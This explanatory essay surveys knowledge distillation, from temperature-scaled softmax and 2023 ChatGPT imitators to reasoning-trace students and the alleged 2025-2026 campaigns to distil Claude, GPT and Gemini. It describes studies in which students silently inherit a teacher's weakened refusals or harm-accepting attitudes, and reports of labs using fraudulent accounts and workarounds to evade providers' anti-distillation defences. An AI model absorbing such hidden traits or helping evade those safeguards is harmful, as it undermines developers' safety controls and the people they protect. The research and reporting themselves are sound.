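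A good digit classifier is so confident that most of the useful information in its output is in the tiny probabilities it gives to the wrong digits. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of one image of a 2 that has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another for which these are reversed. The first 2 looks slightly like a 3 and the second slightly like a 7. Probabilities this small have almost no effect on the loss, so the student would learn almost nothing from them.

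The remedy was to divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. In the digit test T was 20, which gives the 3 about half the weight of the 2 in the first image (10 to the power −6/20 is 0.50) and the 7 about a third (10 to the power −9/20 is 0.35). The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and goes back to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

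The gradient becomes (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. If T is large and both sets of logits average zero, this is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where the vᵢ are the teacher's logits and N is the number of classes. Training then pulls each of the student's logits towards the teacher's, even for answers to which the teacher assigns very low probability. A very small student can't match them all. With 300 or more units in each layer, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well, but with only 30 units the best temperatures were between 2.5 and 4, which give less weight to differences between very unlikely answers.

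The most surprising result came from a student that never saw a 3. The researchers removed every 3 from its training images, and it still recognised 87 per cent of the 1,010 3s in the test set. It had learned about the shape from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. Most of its 133 mistakes on 3s came from one badly set number, the bias, which is a constant that the network adds to the logit for a class. When the researchers raised the bias for 3, the student missed only 14 of them. (They picked the correction that worked best on the test set, so 14 is a little flattering.)

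The method also worked on a Google speech model similar to the one in Android voice search. A single network distilled from ten such models closed 86 per cent of the gap in accuracy between one model and the ten combined, measured on short slices of sound.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Hinton and his co-authors had full access to their teacher, but in 2023 several groups tried to imitate ChatGPT using only text. Stanford's Alpaca was a version of Meta's open LLaMA model, fine-tuned on the outputs of an OpenAI model. The developers of Vicuna, a similar model, reported that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

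Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators. They used about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a website, plus about 37,000 answers from a research collection and public chat servers. All of it was already online, so they didn't have to send OpenAI any requests. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

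At first the results looked excellent. About 70 crowd workers compared answers without knowing which model had written each one, and rated around 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Results were very different on tests with fixed answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators also failed to improve on tests of general knowledge and programming, and more imitation data didn't help.

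The imitators had learned style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time, and the imitator with the most training did so 81 per cent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83 per cent of the time, so by that measure the imitator had closed 97 per cent of the gap. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explained how one RL algorithm improves on another, with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right, but the imitator's was completely wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer either.

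Gudibande and colleagues attribute the difference to where a model's knowledge comes from. A model picks up nearly all of it in pretraining, and their imitation data were roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining dataset. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model how to present the knowledge it already has. It can even do harm, because training a model to give confident answers to questions it can't answer teaches it to guess.

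Imitating one narrow ability worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions, and trained on those. The 13-billion-weight model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 64 per cent of the gap with ChatGPT. I would not read all of that gain as new knowledge, because the test requires an exact match and the training examples had the right format.

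 Exact matching probably explains part of the drop after the chattier training too.

Starting from a larger LLaMA improved the imitators far more than adding imitation data did. The paper therefore advised developers of open models to work on better base models, and base models got much better over the next two years.

### What reasoning traces changed

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large gain from very little data. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. From these they picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

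The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, which closed 70 per cent of the gap to Gemini's score of 60.0. The test has 30 problems, so these scores mean 8, 15 and 18 correct answers in a single run. The researchers raised the student's total to 17 with "budget forcing", which makes a model keep working when it is about to stop. The two extra correct answers came from this change to inference, not from the teacher.

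Larger datasets gave better students, but with quickly diminishing returns. All the models in this table have 32 billion weights and come from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Training examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
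| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave a score of only 36.7 per cent on AIME. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to 53.3 per cent, but took more than 50 times as much computation as training on the selected 1,000.

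The correctness of the teacher's answers seems to have mattered much less. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 answers correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to capture the reasoning process. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) later tried many ways of filtering out bad answers and found none that clearly beat training on everything. DeepSeek had carefully removed wrong answers from its own samples, but this may have helped less than one would expect.

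Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples achieved a lot, even though 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output had achieved little. The s1 paper suggests that the student had already been trained on a lot of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activated it. This is close to the explanation from 2023, but Qwen2.5 had far more to activate than LLaMA, and could already solve 84 per cent of the MATH-500 problems. The kind of data probably mattered too. A reasoning trace demonstrates habits, such as checking a step or trying another approach, that apply to thousands of problems, whereas a fact such as who won a particular election helps with only one question.

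According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini and did better than the first. So the project worked with both a closed teacher and one that anyone could download.

### The best teacher is often not the strongest model

The OpenThoughts project ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes good training data for reasoning. In each, the researchers changed one step in preparing the data, produced 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned the same model of 7 billion weights. They then combined the best choices into a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The resulting student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0 per cent for the student of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

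Their teacher was QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance problems, but training on QwQ's answers produced better students. When the training questions were about maths, students of QwQ averaged 44.2 across all the tests, compared with 41.6 for students of R1 and 30.6 for students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

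Nobody has fully explained what determines how closely a student model matches its teacher. Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that open projects have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. He concludes that distillation may not depend on the most advanced closed models. If he is right, restricting access to those models would slow other developers less than the models' benchmark lead suggests.

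Comparisons between students need care, because different ways of running the same test can give very different scores. Guha and colleagues list DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student at 33.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists it at 49.1 per cent. OpenThinker3's score of 53.7 per cent is 20.5 points above the first figure but only 4.6 points above the second.

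### Gains on other tasks

The size of the student limits what it can learn, especially on hard problems. In figures Epoch AI collected for R1's distilled students, the student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 per cent on MATH-500 and 72.6 per cent on AIME, a harder test. The student with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9 and 28.9 per cent. A company that looked only at MATH-500 might think the smaller student was nearly as capable as one about twenty times its size.

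Epoch AI also estimated that distillation had reduced the pretraining compute the students needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. It treats the large difference between the two tests as a reason not to rely on either. For a broad range of abilities, it guesses that the saving is several-fold, based on what it calls patchy evidence. It also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall, which was also the weak point of the imitators in 2023.

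*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) is one of the better-controlled studies. The teachers were several variants of Qwen3-32B, which answered the same questions in science, maths and engineering. The researchers kept only questions that every variant had answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on correct answers from a single teacher. The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, which each have 7 or 8 billion weights.

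All three students improved on questions from the same exam, MMLU-Pro, that the researchers had held back. They also improved on 5,753 questions from its eight non-science subjects, none of which had appeared in training. But their scores on GPQA Diamond, a different science test, and on following instructions mostly stayed close to where they had started. The students had learned something that carried over to new subjects, but part of what they learned may have been how to handle that particular exam.

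OpenThinker3 shows a similar limit. It did well on new competition problems in maths and programming that its developers had set aside until the end, but it scored 10.2 per cent on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. That was slightly below DeepSeek's student model, which scored 12.4 per cent.

In another experiment, the student stayed well behind its teacher even on an ordinary test. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) used a teacher that scored 72 per cent on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, to train a student that scored at most 52 per cent.

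None of this shows how much a large developer gains by distilling a competitor's model. CNAS points out that measuring the gain directly would require training the developer's model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could result from distillation or from Chinese companies concentrating on useful skills.

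Lambert thinks distillation now contributes less than it used to, because developers do much more RL after the first round of SFT. He expects it to be most useful when a company moves into a field where it is far behind and needs good examples to start with. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for part, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

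A student can also acquire a trait that isn't visible in its training data. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, when they found that students took on traits of a modified teacher from data unrelated to those traits. Other researchers have found it in students trained only on sequences of numbers.

Their work suggests that the effect may fail when the teacher and the student come from different base models. A likely reason is that the most direct way for training to reproduce the teacher's output is to repeat the change that made the teacher different, which works only if both models started from the same weights.

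König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a trait passes from teacher to student. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by varying amounts, had it answer about 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the answers. Then they gave the teacher and the student 100 harmful requests. Their measure is nearly the same as the share of the gap, and its starting point is a control student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers.

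In the strongest case with Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher went from complying with 4 requests to complying with 92. Its student complied with 60, and the control student with 6. The student had therefore picked up 61 per cent of the teacher's change (54/88) from answers to harmless questions.

Llama-2-7B was more resistant. It complied with only 5 requests when its teacher complied with 45, but with 25 when its teacher complied with 94. König and colleagues tested only two small models and used another model as the judge, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

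The requirement that student and teacher share a base model is also less strict than it first seemed. Tang and Yen gave their teachers different attitudes to harm. Each model had to act as a manager in scenarios where reaching a goal carried a stated risk of hurting people. One teacher avoided the harm in 24.9 per cent of cases and another in 56.3 per cent. The teachers' answers to the science questions were all correct and contained no harmful requests or refusals.

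The students still diverged. Granite avoided harm in 28.1 per cent of cases after training on the first teacher's answers and in 51.5 per cent after training on the second's. That gap is three-quarters of the gap between the teachers, even though Granite comes from another company. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 88 per cent. The effect was much weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and those teachers hardly changed Granite.

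Much of the difference between the two Granite students came from about 2 per cent of the positions in the training text, where the other teacher would have chosen a different next token, often an ordinary word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training cut the difference from 23.5 points to 9.5, but leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce it. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect.

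The effect also appeared in on-policy distillation, where the students trained on none of the teacher's text, though the differences were smaller, at 7 and 9 points. So a developer can't be sure that reading through the training data, or having another model rephrase it, will remove the teacher's influence.

### Whether safeguards transfer

The Frontier Model Forum describes adversarial distillation as transferring a model's capabilities without its safety measures. Experimental results are more mixed and depend heavily on what the student trains on.

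Models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT picked up some of its safeguards. Their training data included ChatGPT's refusals and its cautious handling of offensive material, and their output became less toxic as they trained on more of this data. Copying ChatGPT's style was enough for this because declining a request politely is largely a matter of style.

A dataset of maths or programming answers contains few refusals for the student to copy, and training on it can weaken safeguards the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The study used a method that trains only a small add-on to the weights, so the size of the effect might differ when all the weights are trained.

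Reasoning students can get better in one area and worse in another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones:

- On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave toxic output 20.3 per cent of the time, against 17.7 per cent for the ordinary ones.
- They agreed with stereotypes about twice as often, at 10.5 per cent against 4.9.
- They leaked private information much less often. In one test that told the models to protect it, the rate was 5.1 per cent against 22.4.
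- They declined to answer only 8 per cent of questions about events after their training data ended, so they usually guessed.

Using a safe teacher and training for safety doesn't guarantee a safe student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds a safety gap between teachers and students that doesn't simply shrink as models get larger or more capable. A weak teacher can also make a stronger student less useful. A model with 14 billion weights lost about half its general usefulness when the researchers trained it on safety reasoning from a model with 1.5 billion.

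Tang and Yen found no consistent relation between the teacher's attitude to harm and the student's willingness to comply with openly harmful requests, although the same students had clearly changed in the manager scenarios. A developer who tested only openly harmful requests could easily miss the change. Further training on preferences made the students more careful, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful than a student of the ordinary teacher. Anyone who distils a model has to test the student's safeguards separately, even if the teacher's are well documented.

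### Similar behaviour and identical weights

Even a perfect imitation of a teacher's outputs would not reveal its weights.

A tiny network with two weights, which computes w₂ × max(0, w₁x), shows why. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6x for any positive x and zero otherwise, and with w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 1 it is exactly the same. Nobody could tell the two versions apart from their outputs, however many inputs they tried. A large network has an enormous number of such equivalent sets of weights.

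The two networks in the 2015 digit test were different sizes. For ordinary 784-pixel digit images, the large one works out at about 2.4 million weights and the small one at about 1.3 million. Savani and colleagues treat attempts to recover a model's actual weights through queries as a separate field of research.

A copy of a model's weights gives the same probabilities as the original for every possible input, so it has the same refusals, gaps and odd habits. A distilled student is fitted only to a sample of its teacher's outputs. It may be nearly as good as its teacher at competition maths but much worse at recalling facts, and its developer has to test it to find out where it falls short.

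In the experiments on weakened refusals, however, teacher and student shared almost all of their weights because both were versions of the same published model. The student got those weights from the download, and training on the teacher's answers only adjusted them. Nearly identical weights are therefore good evidence that two models have a common origin. Similar answers are much weaker evidence of distillation, because models trained on the same public text, some of it written by ChatGPT, can also resemble each other.

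## The campaigns to distil Claude, GPT and Gemini, 2025 to 2026

In a published experiment, the researchers know which teacher each student learned from. A company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model can usually see the requests it received and the answers it sent back, but not what the competitor did with those answers. Nearly everything the public knows about unauthorised distillation of the leading American models comes from the companies that sell them and from the US government, and most of it doesn't show how the answers were used.

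### The first accusations

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, when it suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the reasoning of OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to US lawmakers. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models and of hiding its methods to get past OpenAI's defences. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

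Google published a report on threats to its Gemini models in the same month. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google's security team had tracked more than 100,000 prompts intended to expose and reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had countered them automatically. It attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world but named none.

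Anthropic, the maker of Claude, accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. An exchange is a request and the model's reply. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000, about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

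Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the three developers therefore went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

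### The disclosures of September 2026

On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, issued a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said these six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

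Anthropic's second disclosure, a chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out the same month. It covers seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
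| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

(The last column is a simple division that takes May to July as 92 days.)

The counts cover such different periods that the totals alone are misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day. The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Better detection may account for part of that rise.

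OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern, and that by 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI says it then fully stopped the operation. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

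The campaign against OpenAI was far smaller than the ones Anthropic describes, and it was spread thinly, with four prompts per user over the two days. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A provider that looked only for unusually busy accounts would have been much more likely to catch Alibaba's campaign than the one against OpenAI.

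### What the companies allegedly did with Claude

The totals cover quite different operations, and a few of them aren't distillation at all.

The most straightforward method is to save Claude's answers and use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Anthropic says Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then turned the text into training examples for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. In the February disclosure, Anthropic described DeepSeek doing something similar on a small scale. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek did this to teach its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

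Other requests used Claude as a grader or an editor. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, as a reward model does in RL. Zhipu had Claude judge its models' outputs, filter its training data and clean up reasoning traces. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, most of them for cleaning text that Zhipu had already collected.

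Cleaning training data is normally a borderline case of distillation, but Zhipu's case is clearer because, according to Anthropic, the text being cleaned was Claude's own reasoning, captured earlier. The student model would therefore be learning from Claude whichever model did the editing. The 3 million exchanges could have produced far fewer than 3 million training examples, since each example may have taken several exchanges.

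Some companies wanted Claude to produce material for RL. Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had it use records of programmers' sessions to rebuild the software environments they had been working in. Whether this counts as distillation depends on what Claude supplied. If Claude wrote the tests that decide which attempts get a reward, part of the training signal came from Claude. If it wrote only the questions and the answers came from elsewhere, the student model learned from its own attempts, which is less like distillation.

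Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need to send Claude any requests to get training text. The vendors had got the records from services that people used to reach Claude, which stored and sold the conversations. MiniMax allegedly set up such a service itself, through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers from this that its purpose was to collect training data. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations either company obtained.

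Some customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were allegedly getting answers from Claude. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some requests from people who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

Forwarding by itself is only resold inference. A customer asks Kimi a question, Claude answers it, and no model's weights change. This may well deceive the customer and break Anthropic's terms, but it becomes distillation only when the company saves the exchange and trains a model on it. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the forwarded exchanges and had software for turning them into training data, but doesn't say what share Moonshot used.

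A company that forwards its customers' requests to a strong model would have good reason to keep the exchanges. Lambert observes that collecting good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. Each exchange gives the company a realistic prompt and a strong model's answer, and the customer may be paying for it.

Xiaomi apparently answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations and later ran them through Claude to produce data for SFT and RL. Most of the requests to Claude began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect prompts.

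The customers' information went to Anthropic along with their questions. In one forwarded request, someone Anthropic believes worked with the Chinese military asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another request, sent through DeepSeek, exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their requests.

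Several of the companies also used Claude as a programmer. Alibaba used it to build internal systems and research model designs, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. The companies did not train models on Claude's output in these cases, so this was inference, even if they later used the software for distillation.

The two American companies' definitions don't separate these operations. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help "train, reproduce, or improve" another. That easily covers grading and cleaning, and arguably covers code for a training program. Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract and replicate a model's capabilities without permission. A small company that openly trained on a few thousand Claude answers would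 fall outside this definition, even though the training would be the same.

### The replies

When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations or to requests for comment. Before Anthropic's disclosures, DeepSeek had told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that denial did not address Claude.

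In April 2026 the White House accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

Anthropic, Google and the three agencies all call distillation a legitimate technique, but they object to its use without permission. Anthropic also objects to the false identities and stolen payment details behind many of the accounts.

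### Whether the evidence holds up

The advisory is the weakest of the main documents, at least in its details. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it could not have used either model to train the original version. Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give.

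Most of the list has the same problem, because Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 all appeared after R1. That leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini". None of these is a reasoning model, and the list doesn't include o1, the OpenAI model that people had suspected R1 was copied from.

The agencies may have meant every version of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025. Claude 3.7 could then have contributed to the R1 update of May 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 to a late version of V3. But the agencies describe R1 in the same passage as "released in early 2025", and they use the campaign to argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading. That figure is for the original V3, from December 2024, which can't have been distilled from either Claude model because neither existed yet.

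The list of Moonshot's alleged teacher models was compiled carelessly in other ways. It names one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and as "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so anyone may download it and train on its outputs.

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available line of models. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have affected K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot mentions Opus, an older line, and the only attempt to distil Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have unpublished information, but the public evidence doesn't support this claim.

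These errors are a good reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was distilled from which, but they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

Anthropic's attributions are more specific. In February it said it had linked the accounts to the companies using network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It used data from DeepSeek's requests to trace them to particular researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. Such evidence could identify a company fairly reliably, but outsiders can't check it because they haven't seen the underlying records. OpenAI has published even less. Johnson found no technical evidence in its report for blaming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to give more "for security reasons".

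Sorting the traffic by company must also be difficult. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of the pools Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If several companies and many ordinary customers share a reseller, the count for any one company depends on how well Anthropic can tell their requests apart. Anthropic hasn't published an error range for its counts.

Anthropic is surprisingly confident about what companies did with Claude's answers, for instance that Alibaba used them in three versions of Qwen, but it doesn't explain how it knows. It probably learned some of this from the requests themselves. If a company had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, as SenseTime allegedly did, Anthropic could see much of the company's work in those requests.

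Another clue, which anyone can see, is that some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to SFT on Claude's reasoning text, but a model can also pick up such phrases from web pages that contain Claude's answers. These introductions also can't show how many answers a company used or how it got them.

Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion too. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and in February it argued that progress by Chinese developers doesn't show that the limits have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The traffic counts alone can't establish this, because they show how much the companies asked Claude, not how much their models improved.

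### How much text the companies collected

As a first step towards an answer, Lambert converted the exchanges into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published the day Anthropic made its February disclosure. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The roughly 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax would then come to 164 to 410 billion tokens, and he put the total at about 150 to 400 billion. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used an SFT dataset of 20 billion tokens, and he thought a dataset ten times that size would be reasonable.

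CNAS compares Lambert's total of 150 to 400 billion tokens with Epoch AI's estimate that the whole SFT dataset for DeepSeek-R1 contained 6.4 billion. It concludes that the extracted text would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude", even if divided among the three companies. But a third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, which is roughly one order of magnitude rather than several.

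On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens and DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion, which is less than the dataset DeepSeek had used for R1 a year earlier. Lambert expected DeepSeek's collection to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that it was done by a small team that most of the company didn't know about.

That guess has looked weaker since September. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July were about 80 times its February total, a volume that is hard to explain as a small team's experiment. Some of the exchanges were forwarded customer requests, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how many.

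If the same assumption held for Alibaba, its 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That is at least 75 times Olmo 3's SFT dataset and far more than SFT normally needs. Lambert puts typical SFT datasets at around a million prompts. Alibaba may have used some of the text in earlier stages of training, or discarded most of it and kept the best. The average exchange may also have been much shorter than Lambert assumed, or a large part of the traffic may have been programming and other ordinary work. The public figures don't show which of these explanations is right, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learned.

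### How much it helped

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. He thinks Claude is an especially useful teacher for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. But in large-scale RL, most of the computation goes into the model's own attempts, which text from Claude cannot replace.

He is also unimpressed by the reports that Claude was used as a grader in RL. He calls such graders messy and argues that developers couldn't afford to use the strongest models that way throughout a large training run. He thinks the samples Anthropic reported were more likely for a small experiment or for getting an internal model started. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone who works at the AI company Zyphra, supports the same overall view that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that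 the big improvements come from RL with answers that a program can check.

CNAS argues that the effort Chinese companies have put into distillation suggests it is paying off. They are capable firms in a very competitive market, so putting that much effort into something that didn't work "would be a remarkable strategic error". It also cites Chinese engineers who have spoken of their industry's reliance on distillation, and notes that China's industry for selling expert-written training data is less developed than America's. That might leave Chinese AI companies with few alternatives.

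Companies' behaviour shows that distillation is worth its price, but the price is fairly low. The Zyphra author says that his own company also distils other models, because hiring people to write the data is slow, expensive and annoying, and the quality is much the same. He thinks there are plenty of Chinese experts who could do the work if necessary. Lambert describes distillation as a way to buy more computing power, since a company with money but not enough chips can pay to use a model running on someone else's. Distillation would be worthwhile even if it saved a company only a few months.

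Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve a model's programming, reasoning and agentic work, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is probably the most relevant experiment anyone has done, because Anthropic has the actual teacher model. But it published no scores and didn't name the student models. Its claim that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to a distilled model is also stronger than other researchers' mixed results support.

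Whether a company could overtake a rival by distilling its models is a separate dispute. Epoch AI regards training on a rival's outputs mainly as a way to catch up, although catching up can make it easier to overtake the leader later. Lambert thinks a distilled model can surpass its teacher, as Claude Sonnet once surpassed Opus, Anthropic's larger model. He credits much of this to how well Anthropic distilled Opus into Sonnet. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese company would overtake an American one this way.

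The best outside test would be to see what happens when the supply stops. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted a temporary setback for some companies, with independent developers hit hardest because the large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

The first report of such a setback came on 26 November 2026. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, according to a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

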